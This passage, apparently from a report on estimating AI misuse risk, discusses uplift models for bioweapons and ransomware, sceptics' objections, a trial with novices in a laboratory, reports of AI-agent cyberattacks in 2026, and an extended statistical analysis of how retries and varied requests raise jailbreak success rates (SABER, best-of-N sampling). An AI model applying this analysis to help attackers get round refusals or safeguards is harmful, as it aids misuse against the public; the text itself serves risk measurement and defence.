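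Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Some are easier to make conservative than others.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is probably the most doubtful. The formula uses the same *a* for the risk with and without AI, so it leaves out people who would try only because of AI. Yet much of the fear about AI and biological weapons concerns people who would never have considered such an attack while it was out of reach. If the safeguarded model in the worked case led 100 extra novices with the same range of patience to try, expected successes would double to 2.0 and the uplift would rise from 0.77 to 1.77. A developer could use a higher *a* for the world with AI, but would need some evidence of how many more people would try because of a capable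 model.

The claim that AI matters only by saving attackers time has a similar weakness, because measuring hours saved misses other possible effects. A model might help an attacker choose a more vulnerable target, which would raise the damage from each success. It might also make planning an attack less lonely or less frightening.

Real actors are also unlikely to keep making the same requests in the same order when safeguards block them. They could skip the hard questions, try another company's model or look up a missing step elsewhere. An actor who adapts will do at least as well as one who doesn't, so on this point the formula understates the risk. Letting testers tackle the requests in any order partly offsets this. The limit on useful answers per day depends heavily on the harm. In the paper's example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. That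 may be fair for slow laboratory work, but it would make little sense for someone writing software, who can test an answer within seconds and ask again.

The assumption of independence matters less, because the model calculates an expected number of successes. In the worked case, the expected total of 1.0 holds without that assumption, although the 64% chance of at least one success depends on it.

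The authors call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also say that this kind of safety case is hard to justify for harms that need only a small number of requests. The equations show why. If an attacker needs 300 answers, a safeguard that adds an hour per answer takes up 300 hours, and the developer has many chances to notice. If one answer is enough, the delay is only an hour, and the harm may be done before anyone can repair the fault. The two-week minimum would also exclude such an attacker from the count.

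The safety case is also limited to novices, so it needs a separate argument that the model gives no dangerous help to anyone else. Some of the most determined actors will be experts or organised groups with far more than $30,000, and the time lost to safeguards may matter little to them.

### Counting attackers and attacks separately

Cybercrime has plenty of organised groups, and researchers have modelled them in a way that lets AI change how many people attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each one they estimate

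expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

Here an attempt is an attack on a single target, so one gang may make hundreds in a year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online account of the same work, explains that actors and attempts are estimated separately because AI might increase the number of attacks either by enabling new people to attack or by letting existing attackers do more. A single figure for attack frequency would hide the difference.

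The most fully documented case concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage these gangs would do without significant help from AI. They started from about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by a larger group. They estimated that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, and that 80 of those targeted companies of this size. About 32 of the 80 would both steal and encrypt the victim's data, and about ten of those would get in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet.

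For attempts per gang they had three rough figures. The time needed for each attack suggested 150 a year, the past record of successes suggested 350, and the need for a steady income suggested 400. They settled on 200, giving the most weight to the limit on the gang's time. The full sum was:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

These ten gangs make about 128 successful attacks a year in total. At least one success is practically certain, even though there are very few actors and each attempt has only a 6.4% chance. Stopping one gang would prevent about 13 successes and $10 million of damage if nobody took its place, but others might. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68 after police disrupted LockBit, once the most active of them. The ten dangerous people in the opening example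 had no successors, so banning them looked more effective than it might be in a profitable criminal market.

The researchers then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had unrestricted use of AI, either the best models of October 2025 or a stronger AI able to solve every task in two tests of hacking ability. The table gives the most likely values for the ransomware case, with 90% ranges in brackets. The bottom row is the product of the most likely values.

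| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | about 2,600 | about 4,400 |

With the stronger AI, the number of attacks more than doubles. Most of the growth comes from new gangs. The number of gangs rises by nearly 80%, while each gang makes only 25% more attempts. But the ranges are wide enough to include no growth at all.

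The volume of attacks generally rose in the other scenarios too. It rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs and for data theft by very small groups using bought passwords, where the attackers start with the least skill and money. The largest source of change varied across the nine scenarios but was never the number of attempts per actor. The results therefore do not support a general rule that AI mainly adds attackers or mainly makes them more successful.

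Cybersecurity specialists at a workshop on the ransomware case gave reasons why AI may not simply multiply attacks. Some argued that AI could drastically shorten the slowest technical work, such as finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Others doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, since each attack draws attention. Some thought the main barrier for new gangs was being accepted into the criminal trade, which takes money and a reputation that AI doesn't supply. LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously from a name they know. But other participants expected newcomers to work without an affiliation, using old ransomware code that is already public.

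These results deserve less confidence than their detail suggests. Nine human experts gave estimates for the ransomware case only. For the other eight scenarios, and for the figures with AI in the table above, the researchers asked a language model to answer as five imaginary experts. In the ransomware case, the only one where they could compare the two, the model came close to the humans on probabilities but gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. The view that a few people pose the danger depends most on the estimates of quantities, which are the least reliable.

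In the espionage scenario, the estimated number of attacks fell when the spies had the AI available in October 2025. The simulated experts predicted that the tools would hinder such skilled people, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which pulled the averages down. Murray and colleagues think both effects contributed to the fall, and they warn against using any of their exact figures to make decisions.

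They also leave out safeguards because, they say, determined actors can currently get round them. They suggest accounting for safeguards by also multiplying by the chance that an actor gets unrestricted access. That factor should apply only to the uplift, because gangs that fail to jailbreak a model can still attack as they did before. If half the gangs in the ransomware case had access to the stronger AI, a rough estimate would be 3,200 attacks, halfway between 2,000 and 4,400. Halving the 4,400 would give 2,200 and greatly overstate the safeguards' effect. Clymer and colleagues' measurements of time lost could supply the missing factor. Their work treats safeguards in detail but keeps the number of attempts fixed.

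Multiplying averages also assumes that all the factors are independent, which Krys, one of the researchers, calls a limiting assumption. In practice, criminals who learn that an attack has become profitable will attempt it more often. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 10 gangs that succeed 5% of the time and one with 30 gangs that succeed 15% of the time. If each gang makes 100 attempts, the average number of successes is (50 + 450) ÷ 2, or 250. Multiplying the average of 20 gangs by the average success rate of 10% gives only 200. Krys says that the researchers could model such links, but that experts would then have to estimate more numbers.

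Separate estimates of the chance of success and the number of actors and attacks can be useful even when multiplying them gives a poor total. One commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts that people learn much from the multiplication, and the total can indeed be no more reliable than the guess at how many gangs exist. But two thousand attacks a year might come from ten gangs or from two thousand amateurs who try once each. Police could reasonably pursue the ten gangs one by one, while against the amateurs it would make more sense to strengthen the safeguards and the companies' own defences.

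## The view that such sums overstate the danger

Both views described so far multiply a number of people by a chance of success. Sceptics accept this method but doubt the numbers used, and some think it counts the wrong event. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises an argument by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Ord holds that as biotechnology becomes easier to use, the pool of people that might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. But we can't judge how much this growth matters unless we know how likely the smaller pool was to contain such a person. If the chance was one in a billion, a pool a million times larger raises it to about one in a thousand. If it was one in a thousand, the larger pool would contain about a thousand such people.

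Sceptics have four main arguments: the inputs to these sums are guesses, a harmful answer is only one step towards harm, much of the help is available elsewhere, and over a billion people have used AI with few catastrophes. Not every sceptic accepts all four, and some are quite worried about AI.

### Guesses multiplied together

An expected count is a product, so if one factor, such as p, is ten times too high, the count is too. Calculations with more factors have more room for error. If each of five factors is off by a factor of three, all in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3^5, or 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. By that standard, Righetti's wide range for the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is not unusual.

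For biological attacks, the factors come mostly from experts' judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated how language models might change the risk. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Nobody could check that fivefold rise against past cases, because the abilities were hypothetical.

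Early research gave forecasters little evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the studies of the time as nascent and often speculative. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay, traces the sources of the biological claims in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open-source language models. The paper's best evidence was a set of statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest traced back to a single experiment that could not measure uplift because it had no control group doing the same work without AI.

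Poor inputs don't justify assuming a low risk, though. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes a year is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The average is 0.037, nearly four times the middle value, because the highest value makes up most of the total. A tenfold error in the expected number barely changes the chance of at least one fraud when hundreds are expected, but it greatly changes the chance of at least one catastrophe when one or fewer is expected. Guesswork therefore matters most for rare disasters, which also have the fewest past cases to learn from.

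Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists errors that inflate the value of reducing the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. One is to focus on cumulative risk, which builds up over a long future, instead of the risk in a single period. The same mistake is easy to make with misuse. At Righetti's 1.05% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in a century is 65.2%. Removing the whole risk for one year would lower that only to 64.8%. Quoting the 65% to justify a one-year precaution therefore greatly overstates its benefit, although this does not make the yearly risk any smaller.

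### The steps after the answer

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can judge most questions of misuse by looking at a model alone, because so much depends on where and how people use it. They say that information on creating pathogens is readily available on the internet, and that the hard parts for a would-be bioterrorist are getting the raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the weapon.

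Each of these steps lowers the chance of harm. If 1,000 people got a harmful answer about pathogens, and one in ten got through each of four later steps, the expected number of attacks would be 1,000 × 0.1^4, or 0.1. Each step also gives the authorities another chance to notice.

That multiplication is only correct if each chance is the chance of success among people who completed the earlier steps. Suppose 100 people get a harmful answer and face three more steps. Five of them are competent and have an 80% chance at each step, while the other 95 have a 5% chance. The average chance per step is 8.75%, and using that average for all three steps gives 0.07 expected successes among the 100. The correct number is 2.6, nearly forty times higher, and almost all of it comes from the competent five. People who complete one step are usually better than average at the next, so multiplying average chances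 can make an attack look much less likely than it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI may help with the later steps too, since a general-purpose tool has some use in almost all knowledge work. They add that most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped would be to have it refuse all bioengineering requests.

Their example of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, suggests that a sum based on harmful answers would understate this kind of misuse. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which never reaches the model. Writing the email requires no jailbreak and may look like ordinary office work, so a failure rate measured on harmful requests leaves it out.

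Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses are. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a more pessimistic reason. He considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can download an *open-weight* model (one whose internal numbers are public), run it without filters and undo its training to refuse. Against chemical and biological weapons, he would rely largely on physical controls, such as restricting ingredients and watching for suspicious purchases. But he also thinks that existing models are already useful to attackers, and that AI currently favours attack over defence in computer security. He argues against relying on refusals but gives no reason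 to expect less misuse in total.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of how much AI helps with the laboratory steps. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instruction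 in biology.

Seventy-six of them were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three, which was not a significant difference.

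The people with AI did somewhat better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

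So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, at which 150 people would have given them 90% power. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. With 6.6% succeeding without AI, doubled odds would mean a success rate of about 12%, and tripled odds about 17%.

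The result makes a jump as large as 7% to 40% very unlikely, but it leaves room for a doubling, which would double the expected number of successes for the same number of attackers. The trial is therefore weak evidence against Amodei's statement that Anthropic's models of the time may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several areas, although a tripling lies just outside the range for a typical task.

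Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a whole project. The models are also well over a year old. During the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, mistakes that better models could avoid. Other difficulties may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

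### Help available elsewhere

The group without AI in that trial is also relevant to the argument that people could have found the help elsewhere. If 1,000 people get a harmful answer and 900 of them would have found the same thing in a textbook, AI has made a difference to only 100. Narayanan and Kapoor call the added danger *marginal risk*, a form of uplift that compares the risk from releasing a model with the risk from existing models and other technology. They say open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial amount in the making of sexual images of people without their consent. Their 2024 judgement about software flaws looks out of date now that attackers run cheap open models to search for them.

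The answer depends heavily on what one compares a model with. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and twelve attackers could get the help they need from either. Withdrawing one model would stop none of them, but withdrawing both would stop all twelve. If one counts only the attacks each model adds while the other remains available, the total is zero, even though AI is responsible for twelve attacks.

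Open-weight models make this a practical problem, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open ones, have historically trailed the leading models by roughly six months to a year. If a skilled attacker can switch to an open model, the safeguards on a leading commercial model may only delay the attack until open models catch up. That is a reason to expect less from any one company's safeguards, but it leaves the total risk from AI unchanged.

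Public information is not equally available to everyone. Somebody who would need three months to find and understand a set of papers may give up, but may carry on if an AI explains them in an afternoon. In Clymer and colleagues' model, saving time alone can produce a large uplift.

### Three quiet years

There is no known case of somebody using a chatbot to carry out an attack that killed thousands of people, although over a billion people use AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the absence of any AI-enabled biological attack as a reason why informed people still disagree about the danger. The rule of three turns this absence into a number. A billion users over three years make three billion user-years. If each user-year is an independent trial with the same chance of catastrophe, then:

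95% upper bound on the yearly chance per user ≈ 3 ÷ 3 billion = 1 in a billion

The bound is a little too tight, since there were fewer than a billion users for much of that time. With an average of half a billion users, it would be one in 500 million.

If each of a billion users has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the expected number is one a year, and the chance of at least one is 63%. But the number of users cancels out when we estimate the risk from a period without catastrophes. Three such years limit the expected number to about one a year, whether a thousand people used AI in that time or a billion. Lowering that limit to one per century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

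Three years without a catastrophe are still some evidence about the risk. If the true rate were one catastrophe a year, the chance of three years without one would be only 5%. At one per decade it would be 74%, and at one per century 97%. The record therefore favours one per decade over one per year by about fifteen to one, but it hardly distinguishes one per decade from one per century. It is evidence against the claim that a catastrophe was almost certain with the models and users of the past three years, but much weaker evidence that the risk is negligible.

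A record without catastrophes is an even weaker guide to next year, because the models keep changing. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations. If the expected number of catastrophes doubled every year as models improved, the total over three years would be 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 times the first year's figure. Three years without a catastrophe cap that total at about 3, so the expected number could be as high as 0.43 in the first year and about 3.4 in the fourth.

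| Yearly growth in risk | Upper bound on expected count, year 1 | Upper bound on expected count, year 4 | Chance of at least one in year 4, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Doubles | 0.43 | 3.4 | 97% |
| Grows tenfold | 0.027 | 27 | over 99.9% |

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the true figures could be a thousand times lower in every row. But the faster the risk grows, the less we can learn from the early years about the next one. If no model until now could have helped anyone cause a catastrophe, we can learn nothing from the three years about a model that can.

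Three billion user-years are also far fewer than three billion independent trials. Most users in one year also used AI the year before, and someone with no wish to kill anyone this year will probably have none next year. Users also share a few models and the same safeguards. Suppose each year carried a 20% chance that a universal jailbreak would spread and lead to a catastrophe, and there were no other danger. Three years would then pass without a catastrophe about half the time, however many people used AI, because there would have been only three trials. An attack that takes a year to prepare would also not yet appear in the record if someone had started preparing it less than a year ago.

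### The attacks of autumn 2026

For cybercrime, there is now evidence of harm. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) writes that on 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Three weeks earlier, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) had reported that experts were seeing far more software flaws but no corresponding rise in attacks on them. Evidence of harm can evidently lag behind the harm by weeks, even when an agency is looking for it.

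The attackers use software that security testers wrote to check their clients' defences. It lets an AI agent search a target's systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human direction. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects have ranged from outages to full control of a victim's systems. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruders gave only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that gave access to a database.

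Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold in a month. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher.

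It is uncertain how much of this rise is due to AI. Nippon.com writes that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but gives no figure. One attack on a cloud provider can expose the data of many companies that each file a report, so 830 reports may represent far fewer attacks. The three-to-five-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a breach, so some of October's reports may concern earlier break-ins.

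The NCSC's account partly supports each side. None of the weaknesses was new, the tools gave a typical attacker no new kind of capability, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen defences outside the model. But the agency also found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An attacker who could always have found a forgotten password by hand can now search thousands of systems for one. Considering only whether the help was available elsewhere would miss that increase.

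The trial and the attack figures concern different harms. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 and tested novices at slow physical work, where most of the difficulty comes after the model has answered. The British and Japanese evidence covers break-ins, data theft and disruption in late 2026, mostly by people who presumably meant to attack computers anyway. An AI agent can carry out several steps of such an attack itself, so far fewer steps remain between a harmful answer and actual harm than in biology. Neither the trial nor the attack figures measure the chance of an attack that kills thousands. The argument from later steps is strongest for biological weapons made by novices and weakest for attacks on poorly maintained computer systems.

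## How much an attacker gains by trying again

An attacker can ask again after a chatbot refuses. If each try independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, after 100 tries and 99.996% after 1,000. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 would then give almost no protection against an attacker willing to try 1,000 times.

Measured success rates rise with retries, but more slowly than this, because the 1% is an average over requests with different chances of success. A model may refuse one request almost every time and comply with another within a dozen tries. In the extreme case, one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, so the success rate is 1% on the first try and still 1% after a thousand.

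Retries of any one request may be independent, but requests differ in their chance of success. Using the average chance for every request always exaggerates how much an attacker gains by trying again.

### The requests that stay unanswered

The *success rate at N tries* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers at least once when someone tries each of them N times. Papers write it ASR@N, where ASR stands for attack success rate. Measuring it directly is expensive, since 1,000 tries at each of 159 requests make 159,000 tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a shortcut called SABER, which predicts the rate at many tries from the results of a few. It uses these symbols:

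- *N*, the number of tries at each request
- *θ* (theta), the chance that one try at a particular request succeeds
- *α* and *β* (alpha and beta), two positive numbers that describe how θ varies from one request to another
- *Γ*, the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, so that Γ(5) is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

Feng and colleagues assume that θ follows a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests with a chance near θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and the average chance is α ÷ (α + β). If α is well below 1, many requests have chances close to zero.

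A request with chance θ stays unanswered through N tries with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the whole Beta distribution gives an exact formula:

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α+β) ÷ Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) ÷ Γ(α+β+N)]

When N is large, this is very close to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α+β) ÷ Γ(β)

The share of requests still unanswered after N tries shrinks roughly as N^(−α). Most of these requests have a chance below about 1 in N of being answered on any one try, and under a Beta distribution the share of requests with chances that low is proportional to N^(−α).

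α determines how quickly the number of unanswered requests falls as an attacker keeps trying. With ten times as many tries, a tenth of the unanswered requests remain if α is 1, but 79% remain if α is 0.1. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means fast growth, which contradicts their own formula.

### An average of 1%

If α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average chance is 0.1 ÷ 10, or 1%. These values are invented, but they describe a plausible kind of model that refuses most requests nearly every time and has a few weak spots. About a third of the requests have a chance below one in a million, half have a chance below one in 16,000, and only about 2% have a chance above one in ten.

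| Tries | Success rate if every request has a 1% chance | Success rate with Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Chance that the next try works after this many failures, with Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 110 |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1 in 10,100 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 50% | 1 in 100,100 |

The last column uses the rule for updating a Beta distribution, which gives the next try a success probability of α ÷ (α + β + f) after f failures in a row. The probability falls with each failure because the failure is evidence that the request was one of the hard ones from the start, not because the request has become harder.

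If every request had a 1% chance of being answered on each try, 299 tries per request would get answers to 95% of them. If the chances instead varied across requests following a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, which also averages 1%, reaching 95% would take about 100 trillion tries per request. An attacker whose request has failed a thousand times would usually do better to change something than to keep repeating it.

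### One goal or any goal

The slower curve applies to an actor who wants one particular thing. An actor who will accept any harmful answer can make a different request each time, so each try is independent and has an average 1% chance of success. Feng and colleagues work out both cases, and the second gives the simple formula again. After 100 tries, the actor with one goal has a 22% chance of getting an answer, compared with 63% for the actor who will accept any harmful answer.

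An actor who will take any harmful answer and an actor with a single goal can both expect an average of one harmful answer from 100 tries. The answers are spread fairly evenly among actors who will take anything, but 78% of actors with a single goal get none, and the rest get between four and five each on average. If a thousand actors each made 100 tries at a separate goal, the provider's records would contain about a thousand harmful answers, but only about 217 actors would have received at least one.

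Most real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. The pair who want to lock up a hospital's computers have one goal, but several programs might achieve it. If any of ten unrelated requests would serve their purpose, trying each one 100 times would give them a 91% chance of at least one answer, compared with 37% for trying a single request 1,000 times. In practice the requests would be related, because a model that recognises one request for ransomware will probably recognise the others. The true figure would therefore lie between 37% and 91%, depending on how consistently the model refuses different requests with the same purpose.

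The success rate at N tries is the chance of success on a request chosen at random from a test set, so it does not translate directly into a particular actor's chance of success. The odds are far worse than average for an actor whose goal is among the best defended, and better for one who can choose among goals.

### How well the curve predicts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three published automated attacks on two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and two *judges*, AI models that label each answer as harmful or not. For each of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, they made 10,000 tries per request, so they knew the true success rate at 1,000 tries. They then predicted that rate using only 100 of those tries, drawn at random for each request.

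Their best version starts from the success rate they have already measured and extends it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Here *n* is the number of tries per request in the small test, and α is the value that best fits that test's results. In the invented case above, a measured 22% after 100 tries gives a prediction of 1 − 0.78 × 0.1^0.1, or 38%, after 1,000 tries. The exact figure is 37%.

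The twelve predictions missed the true rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives this figure, and it matches the average of the twelve errors in the main table. The introduction gives 1.25, which doesn't match the table.

The researchers compared SABER with a cruder method, which missed by 12.04 points. The cruder method estimates each request's chance of success from the share of the 100 tries that worked, then applies the ordinary retry formula to each request separately. This accounts for differences between requests, but it treats any request that failed all 100 times as one that can never succeed, so its prediction for 1,000 tries cannot exceed the success rate already seen at 100. SABER does better because it allows for requests with chances of one in several hundred, which 100 tries will often miss.

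Attacks can differ so much in how much they gain from extra tries that their ranking reverses. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the ADV-LLM attack did better than Text Augmentation on a single try, but Text Augmentation had overtaken it by 15 tries. In the table below, the first three rows are calculated from the α and β values that Feng and colleagues fitted, and the last row is their measurement.

| Tries per request | ADV-LLM (α = 0.16) | Text Augmentation (α = 0.37) |
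|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 93% |

With ADV-LLM, most requests either succeed almost at once or hardly ever succeed, so retries add little. With Text Augmentation, many more requests have a modest chance of succeeding on each attempt, so retries help more. A developer who tested each request once would have judged ADV-LLM the greater danger, but Text Augmentation is more dangerous when an attacker is willing to try a hundred times.

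The predictions were off by up to six points, and nine of the twelve were too low, which is the worse direction for a safety estimate to err. The Beta distribution also fitted imperfectly. Nine combinations passed the researchers' statistical check, one was marginal and two failed, in some cases because too many requests worked nearly always or nearly never.

The models are also easy targets by current standards. After 1,000 tries, at least 72% of the requests had succeeded in every combination, and the lowest average success rate for a single try was about 3%. Feng and colleagues say they could not afford to test the most expensive models. Their results don't show whether the same curve describes a model that complies once in a million tries.

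A given attack may also never work on some requests, because a filter blocks every answer to them. The basic formula doesn't allow for this, since under a Beta distribution every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues extend the formula so that a share π of requests never succeeds and the curve levels off at 1 − π. If π were 30%, the success rate would never exceed 70%, even with unlimited tries. But after 100 failures, a request with no chance of success looks the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance, so a small test does little to show whether the curve levels off or keeps rising slowly.

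### When the judge is wrong

All these figures depend on the judge, and its mistakes add up over retries just as the model's do. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly labels one in a thousand of its answers as harmful. If those mistakes are independent, 63% of requests will have at least one answer labeled harmful after 1,000 tries each.

In the SABER tests of Text Augmentation against Llama, the two judges gave different success rates after 1,000 tries, 98% and 88%. Both figures could be wrong, and neither judge measured whether the answers were correct or amounted to meaningful assistance.

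Repeated attempts help an attacker more when the attacker can tell which answers are right. Someone who asks for a program can run it to see whether it works, so a thousand tries may yield one good program that is easy to recognise. A novice at laboratory work has no such quick test. If they collected ten different DNA sequences from a model, they would still have to find out which was right, so more tries would not necessarily bring them closer to their goal.

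### Successes that recur

If an attacker needs only one answer, it makes sense to count a request as broken after one success in a thousand tries. But this measure overstates how useful a jailbreak is to someone who needs it to work every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) noticed that jailbreaks with a published success rate of 80% might work only five times out of ten. They proposed a stricter measure, which counts a success only if all *k* verdicts on the same jailbreak are "harmful".

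They applied it to four published attacks on five open-weight models. Using ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven set-ups compared.

The fall of 12 to 24 points measures how often the judge's verdict changed, not how often the models refused on later tries. The judge's verdicts were partly random, and when the researchers switched that randomness off, the fall disappeared. In one case, 86% of jailbreaks passed ten verdicts with a consistent judge and only 32% with a very random one. The fall is a good reason to distrust a success rate based on a single noisy verdict, but it is little evidence of how reliably a jailbreak works.

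The appendix has a more useful formula for the reliability of the model itself. If each try at a request independently succeeds with chance θ, all *k* tries succeed with chance θ^k, and the success rate is the average of θ^k over the requests. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), two tries in a row both succeed for one request in 1,000, compared with one in 10,000 if every request had a 1% chance. Although uneven chances make a first success slower to arrive, they make a second much more likely. After a success on the first try, the next try works 10% of the time.

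Attackers need the model to comply reliably when it must carry out many steps. Suppose an AI agent is running a break-in with 20 steps, and the model has a 95% chance of agreeing to each. The agent will get through all 20 without a refusal only 36% of the time. But if it can repeat a refused step, it will need about one extra try in total, on average, so the refusals hardly matter.

Reliability therefore becomes important when a refusal sets the attacker back. The attacker may have only minutes before the victim notices, or a refusal may alert the provider, which can ban the account. Reliability also matters to someone who sells a jailbreak, since buyers will want it to work. For a person who wants one set of instructions and has a week to get it, one success in a thousand tries may be enough.

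### People who learn

The automated attacks in these tests draw every attempt from the same pool. A person can read a refusal and try something different. If that raises the chance of success with each attempt, the curve may climb faster than even the simple formula predicts.

Suppose somebody's first try has a 0.1% chance of success, and they learn enough from each failure to make the next try 10% more likely to succeed. By the fiftieth try, the chance is about 11%, and they have a 70% chance of having succeeded at least once. Without any learning, their chance of at least one success would be 5%. The 10% rate is invented, but the example shows how wrong a forecast from first tries could be. Changing α would not correct the error, because SABER assumes that the chance of success for a given request stays fixed.

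In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, covertly used Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to test what people can do in practice. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

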